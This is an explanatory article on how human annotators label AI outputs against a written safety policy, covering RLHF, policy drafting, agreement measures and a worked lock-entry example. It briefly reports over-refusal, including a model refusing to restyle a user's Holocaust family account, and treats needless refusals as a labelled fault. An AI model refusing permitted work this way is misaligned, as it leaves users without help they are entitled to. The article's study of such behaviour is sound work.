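# Human safety annotation of AI model outputs: applying a written policy, recording reasons and measuring agreement

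## What safety annotators do and why models need them

In safety annotation, people called annotators read what an AI model has written, judge it against the developer's safety policy and record the judgement as a label. The policy is a written statement of which outputs are acceptable. Companies also call annotators labellers, raters, reviewers or crowdworkers. A label may be "safe" or "unsafe", a grade of severity, or a choice between two answers. Annotators may also have to give a rationale, which explains which clause of the policy applies, which part of the text it applies to, and why. Developers use the labels to train and test their models and to build filters around them.

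### Why predicting text is not enough

The models discussed here are foundation models, a term that Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. In the initial training, known as pretraining, the model learns to predict a hidden word or the rest of a sentence that has been cut off. This needs no annotators, because the original text contains the missing words. With enough training on enough text, the model can continue almost any text. A user gives it a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or the start of a document, and the text that the model produces is the response. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly because a model at this stage is unfinished and others still have to build on it.

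Suppose someone asks a model how to open a locked door without the key. The web holds many plausible continuations of that question, including locksmiths' advice, scenes from crime novels and tips from burglars. A model trained only to predict text will produce whatever is likely to come next, because its training measured only likelihood. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

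Early evidence suggested that making a model bigger would not solve this problem by itself. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 further on human judgements and called the result InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result mostly concerns usefulness. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and scores on measures of bias hardly changed.

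Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output, known as red teaming, against models of three sizes. Models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while plain language models and models given only a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless did not. Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the figures are now historical, but developers still train on human judgements.

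### What the labels are for

The most direct way to use an annotator is to have her write the answer. For the question about the locked door, she might suggest calling the landlord or a locksmith, and explain what proof of residence a locksmith will want to see. The developer then trains the model further on pairs of prompts and written answers so that it learns to imitate the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for their demonstrations. Because some of those prompts were delicate, they screened candidates for the job partly by having them answer sensitive prompts and grading the results. Writing answers is slow, so a faster variant has the model write them and keeps for training only the ones that annotators label acceptable.

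Choosing between answers is quicker than writing one. In a preference comparison, the annotator sees two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. The main model then generates responses to new prompts, and training pushes it towards responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine responses at a time, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then used the reward model to score responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. A habit in the labels can therefore carry over to prompts that no annotator saw. If annotators mark down every answer that mentions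 lock picks, the reward model will tend to do the same on those prompts.

Developers also use safety labels outside the main model's own training. One use is to train a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or responses against a safety policy so that the developer can block those that fail. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a guard model for images, which can check what goes into a model that reads images or what comes out of one that generates them. Training a guard model requires examples that follow the policy and examples that break it. Evaluation also requires labels, because a person or a program must judge a model's outputs before the developer can measure how often the model breaks the policy. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had participants try to make DeepMind's chatbot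 Sparrow break a particular rule and then record whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of those conversations. The researchers also used these records to train a classifier to predict rule-breaking, and they used the classifier's output in Sparrow's training. Careless labels in such a project can therefore distort both the model's behaviour and the measurement of how often it breaks the rules.

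### Who does the work

A laboratory writes the policy, sets up the labelling screen and decides how to use the results. A contractor or online marketplace, rather than the laboratory, usually finds and pays the annotators. The annotator reads and labels the outputs, and a reviewer, who may be a more experienced annotator or one of the laboratory's researchers, checks some of the labels and rules on disputed ones. CWA, an American union that organises some of these workers, describes long chains of suppliers and platforms between them and the large technology companies. One of its members rates search quality for Google products but works for Telus, a contractor.

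Early projects relied on small numbers of annotators. OpenAI recruited about 40 people for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can sign up for small paid tasks. They found that roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data.

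Documents leaked in September 2026 show more recent annotation work. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* describes the task, based on the leaked documents. The contractor reads an anonymised excerpt and summarises what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the response and rates them from one to seven. Putting the summary first is sensible because the contractor has to decide what the user wanted before judging how well each response served it. Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the contractors, and payment goes through another company, Mercor.

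Project Lily covers the general quality of responses and is separate from safety review. Its reviewers look for flattery, too many emojis, stock AI phrasing and claims to human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, and other people carry out the manual safety checks. The reporting is good evidence of how a large laboratory organises people to read and rate text, but not of what OpenAI's safety annotators see or which rules they apply. A contractor complained that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted each other, and safety annotators probably face the same problem.

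The laboratories' own documents briefly confirm that people do safety work. A system card or model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training and testing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training material. According to *Anthropic*, an outside digest of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company works with data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written record of the card for Claude Opus 4.8, adds that Anthropic sets its welfare standards in contracts with those platforms. If the record is right, the standards bind the platforms directly and reach workers only through them.

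Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Google's testing is at least partly automated. The internal safety results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, and the card states that they are not human evaluation or red teaming. Google (2025) had already described "autoraters", models that help with evaluation and labelling. These model labellers do an annotator's job under the same policy.

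Meta says that it trains mostly on unlabelled data and that any labels may record safety or human ratings. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which covers Llama 4, lists Meta's disclosed data sources as public datasets, crawling, licensing and product data, with no mention of human annotation. This omission is a gap in disclosure and weak evidence of what Meta does in practice. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) had described employees, contract workers and outside vendors probing the earlier Llama 2 for harmful output.

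### From "harmful" to a written policy

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define "harmless", and they mostly let crowdworkers decide what the word meant. The workers chatted with a model, tried to make it misbehave and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. A pop-up gave them brief instructions titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". The project gathered about 44,000 comparisons this way. The researchers hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make this data as valuable as a smaller set checked more closely.

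The approach worked reasonably well for their purpose. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. But the researchers still gave some workers guidance. They discussed hard cases on Slack, a chat service, with a select group of about 30 workers, and at one stage sent them a message with further suggestions. One was to count factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful, though many people would not consider a wrong date harmful. The message did not go to a larger pool of workers who mainly did red teaming, so two workers could make the same choice and mean different things by it. Bai and colleagues called the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers poor.

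OpenAI had written more detailed instructions a month earlier. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each, and a procedure for conflicts. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness, but annotators could prefer a more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. These instructions were for the final evaluation. When labelling InstructGPT's training data, annotators had followed the opposite priority and put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that deciding when a model should refuse raised design questions that they were leaving for later.

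They also dropped an early question that asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering it took too much guessing about what somebody might do with the text. They replaced it with narrower questions about whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. Annotators can answer most of these from the text alone. But in the locked door example, the annotator still had to decide what counted as promoting illegal activity, which the instructions classed as harmful, because the same method for opening a lock is legal to use on one's own front door and criminal to use on a neighbour's.

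Sparrow's developers took a more rule-based approach in September 2022, dividing good dialogue into 23 short rules. Annotators could understand each rule without reading the others, and they were asked about one rule at a time. Some rules included exceptions. The rule against financial advice, for example, allowed answers to general questions about investment. Glaese and colleagues drew on published research into harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice. They did not claim that the list was complete. Raters still disagreed, because they sometimes lacked the context to judge and some requirements remained ambiguous. But disagreements about the wording of a single rule are easier to resolve than disagreements about what "harmful" means, and written policies have since become ordinary practice. Google, for example, evaluates its models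 against established policies before and after launch.

With a policy of that kind, the work has a natural order. Someone first writes a clause about locks that distinguishes a tenant's question from a burglar's, and annotators apply it to actual responses and write down their reasons. Several annotators label the same responses independently so that the developer can measure how often they agree. Where they differ, someone must find out whether an annotator made a mistake, the clause allows two readings, or people hold different views of what is harmful, and then settle the label. The annotators need training, checking and support throughout. Only then are the labels and rationales used to train a model, and perhaps also a model labeller that applies the clause without the annotators. In practice a project repeats these steps. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, kept rewriting their instructions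 as they found confusing or inconsistent passages.

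## Writing a safety policy that annotators can apply

Before writing any rules, a developer has to decide whose standard annotators will apply. It can ask them for their own opinion of a response, or give them a rule and ask whether the response breaks it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation.

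### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey and suits a researcher who wants to know how views of harm differ between groups of people. As with a survey, the researcher must decide whom the annotators represent and recruit enough of them, which may mean dozens or hundreds of people for each text. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators rate toxicity, but only for 15 texts. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because an unusual label may be a sincere minority view or a mistake, and there is no correct answer to check it against.

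In prescriptive annotation, the developer picks one standard, writes it down and asks annotators to put their own views aside. If two annotators then disagree, either someone misapplied the rules or the rules were inadequate, and the developer can address either problem. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them.

A developer that wants its model to behave consistently needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project never chooses between surveying opinion and applying a single standard, its data will do neither properly. The harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fits this description fairly well, because the researchers trained one model on many crowdworkers' own ideas of harm.

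Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment to see how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open a detailed set of guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. Including the third group let the researchers separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the question's wording.

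| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The full guidelines made a large difference to agreement, but the short definition made none. The first and third groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that people with only a brief definition fall back on their own views.

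The researchers chose posts that had split three earlier annotators two to one, so agreement without guidelines would probably be higher on ordinary posts. The posts were at most 140 characters long, whereas a model's response can run to several pages and may make sense only alongside the prompt. The experiment tested one set of guidelines on one subject, and it doesn't show which parts of the guidelines helped. High agreement shows only that the annotators applied the same standard, which could be a bad one. But annotators were assigned to groups at random and the gap between the groups was very large, so the experiment is good evidence that a one-sentence definition of "harmful" isn't enough.

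### A clause about locks

For the question about opening a locked door without the key, a developer might start with the rule "do not help with crime". An annotator would struggle to apply it, because the response alone doesn't show whose door it is. The rule also sets no minimum for what counts as "help", and even an explanation of how a lock works helps a burglar a little. Nor does the rule protect a tenant who has lost her key, so a cautious annotator could mark down any answer that mentions locks.

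A more usable rule is clause L1, which is an invented example, like the rest of the policy around it:

> L1. A response must not give usable instructions for entering a building or vehicle without permission from someone entitled to enter. It may explain in general terms how locks work and describe lawful ways to get back in.

The annotator now has to decide whether the response contains usable instructions for getting into a building or vehicle, and whether someone entitled to enter has given permission, rather than what is criminal. She can answer most of this from the conversation. The rule's second sentence allows responses that explain why some locks are easier to pick than others or suggest calling the landlord.

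L1 is also much narrower than the rule it replaces. It doesn't cover safes, bicycle locks or phones, so the developer would need other clauses for those. It doesn't define "entitled" either.

### What else the policy has to settle

Annotators need to know whether they are judging the prompt, the response or both. For example, a user might mention that his neighbour is away and ask how to get into her flat, and the model might decline. The prompt is a request for help with a break-in, but the response is harmless. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that many safety datasets contain both a prompt and a response but only one label. Annotators may judge the whole exchange even when their instructions ask only about the response.

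Published datasets differ in what the label applies to. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains about 265,000 questions with answers and labels each question and answer together. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety test covering 13 language settings, labels the query and the response separately. Either approach can work as long as the annotators know which one they are using. Under L1, annotators label the response and read the prompt for context, because any mention of permission is usually in the prompt.

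The policy also needs a threshold for how bad a response must be to break the rule. Ji and colleagues grade unsafe answers on three levels of severity. Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may seriously hurt individuals or do limited damage to groups, and calls for government or professional intervention. Severe harm does widespread and lasting damage to groups, and recovery takes national or international resources.

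Each level combines several criteria, which can conflict. Stealing an old bicycle from a shed is illegal, which suggests moderate harm, but the owner may recover without any help, which suggests minor harm. The policy should specify which criterion determines the level when they conflict. L1 has a single threshold, the word "usable", which the invented policy defines as clear enough for an untrained reader to follow without finding missing steps elsewhere. A list of tools with the steps in order meets that threshold, but a remark that burglars often force windows does not.

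Exceptions need the same care. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves an annotator unsure about a response that quotes such language for teaching. Adding an exception may only lead annotators to disagree about what it covers. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, includes an exception that lets a model rework sensitive text supplied by the user. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wanted her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in youth slang and emojis. The model refused. When the researchers had other models check the refusal against the Model Spec, Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as a violation because of the exception, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it under a different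 passage, which lets a model push back politely against requests that go against the user's interests.

Clause L1 of the invented policy makes an exception for lawful ways to get back into a home, but an annotator can't check whether a user really lives at the address. Under the policy, she must therefore accept the user's account unless something else in the conversation contradicts it. If the user doesn't mention permission, a response that gives usable instructions violates the clause.

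Two clauses sometimes require opposite things, so the writer should decide in advance which takes priority. Zhang and colleagues found that the Model Spec's principle of assuming the user's best intentions often conflicted with its restrictions on dangerous information. In some of their cases, answering broke the restrictions, but refusing broke the principle. L1 could conflict with a clause on emergencies if a user sees a small child shut inside a stranger's car on a hot day. The owner is nowhere near, so nobody has given permission, but the emergency clause would require the model to help. The invented policy puts danger to life above L1.

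The most helpful examples are borderline cases, some that break the rule and some that comply. For each rule in BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues generated a query that broke the rule, then changed it as little as possible to make it comply. They also had GPT-5 rewrite 1,000 unsafe responses as safe ones with the same length, tone, structure and level of detail. Such pairs show annotators which difference matters. A pair for L1 could use the same lock-picking steps with two prompts, one from a man locked out of his own flat and one from a man whose neighbour is on holiday.

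Zhao and colleagues kept only items on which at least four of five models agreed on the label. This filter is reasonable for a test set, but it discards the cases that most need a ruling. Even after filtering, human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average. A policy writer should collect the contested cases, decide how to label them and add them to the examples.

Some cases will remain unclear, and an annotator who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will guess. An "unsure" option lets her record the doubt, but the developer needs to decide how to use those labels. Zhang and colleagues let the models that checked responses choose "ambiguous", and counted that label together with "non-compliant" as a problem. This made sense because they were looking for faults in the Model Spec. A developer who treated "unsure" training labels as "unsafe" would teach the model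 to avoid anything that had puzzled an annotator.

Finally, each clause needs a number and each edition of the policy needs a version number. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so the link between rule and label is lost. With a clause number, they can record it in a couple of characters. Version numbers are needed because developers change their policies, often after studying disagreements. If a later edition of L1 covered bicycle locks, a response labelled "safe" under the earlier edition might now be unsafe, and without version numbers nobody could tell which labels to redo.

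### How much the wording leaves open

Even a policy with all of these parts leaves annotators some latitude. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges. They measured it in two public collections of preference comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues' project. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which response fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. This sorts the pairs into three kinds:

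- consensus, where at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other;
- conflict, where two principles favour different responses;
- indifference, where no principle favours either response.

When principles conflict, an annotator has to decide which one matters more. When none of them supports one option over another, they give her no guidance. When the principles agree, she has nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary.

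Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. Where there was a consensus, annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of cases for general preferences and 14.0% when judging safety alone. Calling these labels "arbitrary" seems too strong, because the researchers found no complete list of the principles behind either dataset and borrowed the 21 principles from another project. An annotator could therefore follow her own instructions faithfully and still go against the consensus.

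Using GPT-4o to define the consensus is another problem. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data. Some of the human annotators' departures from the consensus are therefore probably disagreements with GPT-4o's reading of the principles. The results for conflicts between principles are more informative. In Anthropic's data, the human choices amounted to a rough ranking of the principles. They tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism over being helpful or protecting free speech, but no principle took priority every time.

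*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied the wording of individual rules, using 56 adapted from Anthropic's constitution, a published list of principles for training its Claude models. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in over 85%. One of those two required a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, which is hard to apply to, for example, a request for help with a spreadsheet. Many of the disagreements may be about whether a rule applies at all, so a policy should settle that too.

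He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If p is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, the entropy for a conversation is

D = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With five judges answering yes or no, D is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to keep the rule's wording and tell the judges how to read it, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement between the models. These instructions generally made the judges more consistent, though for some rules only a few of the reading methods helped.

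The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here the researchers used a single model as the judge and had it read each rule in 12 different ways. A rule that a response must "respect" everyone's privacy, property rights and so on had an average entropy of 0.345. When they changed "respect" to "not infringe upon", it fell to 0.096, probably because a cake recipe plainly doesn't infringe anyone's property rights, while judges could disagree about whether it respects them. L1 has the same advantage because it names something a response must not do.

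But rewording a rule to make it clearer may also change what it requires. He and colleagues replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a ban on promoting or condoning them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people they asked to compare the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a neutral history of torture would comply with the new rule and might break the old one. The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended. The judges in these experiments were models, so the exact figures may not carry over to human annotators.

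Zhang and colleagues tested a whole policy, OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated over 410,000 user requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They used the spread of the scores to find requests on which the models behaved very differently. Three judge models then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec and decided by majority vote.

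All five answers failed the check for 1.1% of requests in a random sample and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models differed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the policy may not permit any answer. That is plausible, and they found real contradictions when they read some of the cases. But the failure rates alone can't prove it, because five models could also make separate mistakes on a difficult request.

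The judges often disagreed with each other too. Each pair gave the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. In one answer, a model used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loans. OpenAI's o3 marked this as financial advice without the required disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. In another, a model wrote a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude marked it as inaccurate because of the omission. The two judges applied terms such as "advice" and "factual accuracy" differently, and neither was simply stricter than the other. The researchers had designed the requests to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be higher.

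They also found a different kind of gap. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested lawful ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every answer. L1 has the same weakness. It allows a response to tell a locked-out tenant to call her landlord but doesn't require it, so a bare refusal also complies. A developer that wants the more helpful answer needs another clause or a separate label for helpfulness.

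### How detailed the policy should be

Adding detail to an unclear rule can help, as the hate speech experiment shows, but detailed policies can become very long. Röttger and colleagues mention the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, which ran to 300 pages. To use a document like that, annotators need training, time to look things up while they work, and a screen that makes the right page easy to find. Without these, they will probably work from memory and get little use from the extra detail. Detail also doesn't remove all doubt, since even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation.

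More detail can also create new disagreements. Ji and colleagues found that finer harm categories were harder to keep separate. Labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, had a correlation of 0.55. Two annotators could agree that an answer about tax fraud is harmful but put it in different categories. Buyl and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for principles. Adding principles leaves fewer cases without guidance but probably creates more conflicts. Making each principle narrower reduces conflict but may leave more cases uncovered.

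Lawyers distinguish precise rules, which are predictable but rigid, from broad standards, which can adapt to cases that nobody foresaw. According to He and colleagues, broad standards are safer in a legal system because it has courts, appeals and records of why legislators passed a law. An annotation project can have modest versions of these if reviewers rule on disputed labels, record their rulings and note the purpose of each clause. Annotators can then work with a short clause that requires some judgement. If the labels go straight into training without review, consistent labelling depends much more on the policy's wording, and precision is worth the extra pages.

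The word "entitled" in L1 shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord changed the locks because she was behind on the rent, and asks how to get back in. The policy tells the annotator to believe her, but that doesn't settle whether she is still entitled to enter. The developer could define "entitled" as having a legal right to enter, but annotators would need to know housing law, which differs from country to country. Defining the word as living there would be easier to apply, but it would exclude the owner of a holiday home and make no sense for a car. The developer could also list the possible cases, including separated couples, subtenants and adult children, but the list would keep growing.

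Choosing a definition of "entitled" also means deciding who should be able to get through the door. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a choice about values. The first version of the invented policy leaves "entitled" undefined, so two careful annotators can label the same lock-picking instructions to this tenant differently.

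## Labelling a response against the policy, step by step

Clause L1 leaves "entitled" undefined, but an annotator can settle most of a label before that word matters. Suppose a user writes, "My flatmate changed the lock and my things are inside. How do I get in?" The annotator has three responses to label:

- R1 refuses in one line.
- R2 gives lawful routes: contact the landlord, ask the police for help, or call a locksmith and show proof of tenancy.
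- R3 gives the same routes and adds a paragraph on bypassing the type of lock that flats usually have. The paragraph names a tool and sets out the steps clearly enough for a beginner to follow.

### The procedure

The steps below draw on several projects' published instructions, which differ in order and detail. For each response, the annotator should:

1. Read the whole exchange.
2. Confirm whether the label applies to the prompt, the response or both.
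3. List the clauses that could apply.
4. Mark the words that bear on each clause.
5. Test the clause's conditions, then its exceptions.
6. Grade the severity of any violation.
7. Classify the behaviour as refusal, partial compliance, full compliance or safe alternative.
8. Check for over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows.
9. Record how confident she is.
10. Send the item to a reviewer if no clause decides it.

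### From reading to a verdict

The annotator reads the whole exchange to find out what is known about permission. The user mentions "my flatmate" and "my things", so he lives in the flat or used to, but he doesn't say whether he has a tenancy. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of safety decisions about text and images in which each fact is marked as observed, asserted or unknown. Under that scheme, the changed lock is asserted and the tenancy is unknown. Recording this stops the annotator from guessing about the tenancy and later treating the guess as something the user said.

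Next she confirms what she is labelling, which under the invented policy is the response alone. Without a reminder, some annotators judge the user instead. Even in PKU-SafeRLHF, where one label covers question and answer together, Ji and colleagues count a safe answer to a dangerous question as safe. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning may contain harmful material that the answer leaves out, so a policy should specify whether the label covers it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models, includes such reasoning in the material to check.

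L1 could apply to all three responses. The invented policy's emergency clause doesn't apply because nobody is in danger. Ji and colleagues had annotators check each answer against all 19 of their harm categories before calling it safe. They also told annotators to consider an answer's possible consequences but to avoid "excessive extrapolation". Without that limit, an annotator who imagined the two flatmates fighting in the hallway could label R2 as promoting violence.

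She then marks the relevant words. For one of its tests, the Qwen Team split responses into sentences and had annotators mark the first unsafe one. It chose sentences because annotators often disagree when marking individual tokens. Annotators for He, Cheng and colleagues instead marked the exact text that supported their judgement. Marking the first unsafe sentence is quicker, but it doesn't show where the problem ends. For R3, marking the exact text is more useful because the developer may want to remove the bypass paragraph and keep the rest.

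The annotator next applies the conditions. R1 and R2 both comply, because R1 gives no instructions and R2 describes only lawful ways in, which L1 expressly allows. R3's extra paragraph is usable, so she has to ask about permission. She should do this before turning to the exception for lawful routes. Most of R3 is lawful advice, and if she started with the exception, she might pass the whole response based on its first few sentences.

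The label for R3 now depends on what "entitled" means, and two annotators who both follow the policy correctly reach different answers. One takes it to mean living in the flat. The user calls the other person his flatmate, and the policy requires her to accept his account, so he can give himself permission to enter. She labels R3 safe. The second annotator takes "entitled" to mean having a legal right to enter. The user hasn't mentioned a tenancy and might be a former guest, and the only person who clearly has access has locked him out. He mentions no permission, so she labels R3 unsafe.

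The records in *Guarding with Judgment* can link a fact to a rule as a premise, as an exception or as "unresolved". Under one of its default rules, cases with unclear authorisation go to review, and uncertainty should not automatically lead to refusal. For R3, the annotator would enter "unresolved" and name the word that caused the problem.

If R3 does violate L1, it also needs a severity grade. On the three-level scale that Ji and colleagues use, helping someone break into a flat is probably moderate harm, because it is illegal and may involve the police. But the criteria can easily conflict. In one example from their guidelines, a pupil asks how to punish a classmate by force, and the response suggests ambushing him with an iron rod. The guidelines grade this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. Yet the instructions they gave GPT-4, which suggested labels to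 the annotators, reserved "minor" for harm that doesn't break the law. An annotator who compared the example with that definition could reasonably be confused.

### Refusals and doubts

R1 and R2 both comply with L1, but only R2 answers the user's question. To record such differences, the Qwen Team gave its guard models a separate field for whether a response is a refusal. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the same guard and records the safety label, the type of harm and whether the model refused, all taken from the guard's output.

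A yes-or-no field for refusal is too coarse for some responses. The Qwen Team's definition of a refusal includes any response that "did not comply with the USER's request". If the user had asked how to pick the new lock, R2 would count as a refusal under this definition and be grouped with R1, although "safe alternative" describes it better. For the original question, R2 is full compliance, because the user asked only how to get in. A response that explained how to recover his belongings but declined to discuss entering the flat would be partial compliance.

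Whether a refusal counts as an over-refusal depends on the request as well as on what the response does. R1 is an over-refusal because L1 allows a response to describe lawful ways in. The same reply would be acceptable if the user wanted to enter his neighbour's flat while she was away, though the policy would still have allowed a more useful one. The annotator therefore has to consider what the best response allowed by the policy could have contained. For example, Ji and colleagues' guidelines list a response that answers "What are some profane words?" with several swear words as an example of an unsafe response. Refusing that request would be correct under their policy, but would be an over-refusal under one that allowed plain information about language.

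Confidence is most useful when the annotator attaches it to a particular judgement. She can be sure that R3's instructions are usable but unsure whether the user is entitled to enter, and a single score of "60% confident" wouldn't show which judgement she doubts. He, Cheng and colleagues had annotators judge separately whether a check was relevant, whether the evidence for it was available and whether there was a risk, with "uncertain" as a possible answer to each. If one judgement was unresolved, the researchers could still train on the others.

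The annotator's records for the three responses would look like this:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant words | The whole reply | The lawful routes | The bypass paragraph |
| Verdict under L1 | Complies | Complies | Unresolved because of "entitled" |
| Severity | None | None | Moderate if it violates L1 |
| Behaviour | Refusal | Full compliance | Full compliance |
| Over-refusal | Yes | No | No |
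| Confidence | High | High | High on "usable", low on "entitled" |
| Next step | Submit | Submit | Send to a reviewer |

Some difficult items don't need a ruling on the policy. Ji and colleagues gave annotators a button to withdraw items that they could not sensibly label, such as a one-word prompt, a question about a missing document or a subject that required expert knowledge. The annotator understands R3, however, and withdrawing it would remove the case that shows the policy's author what to fix.

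### Choosing a label format

Few projects collect all of these fields, since each one takes time. The simplest format is a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", which is quick to apply and suits a filter that must either show or block a response. But R1 and R2 get the same label, and the two annotators who read "entitled" differently give R3 opposite labels, which don't show that they agree about everything else.

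Severity grades help a developer decide which violations to deal with first, but they are less informative if most items fall in the same grade. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 72.5% of the unsafe answers were moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. A classifier trained on these labels was much worse at recognising minor harm than moderate harm, with F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.81. The F1 score combines the share of items the classifier put in a grade that belonged there with the share of that grade's items it found. Minor examples were rarer, which may explain part of the gap, but it was probably also hard to decide what counted as minor.

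Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be disputed. R3 would fit this category well. A developer can treat controversial items as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode.

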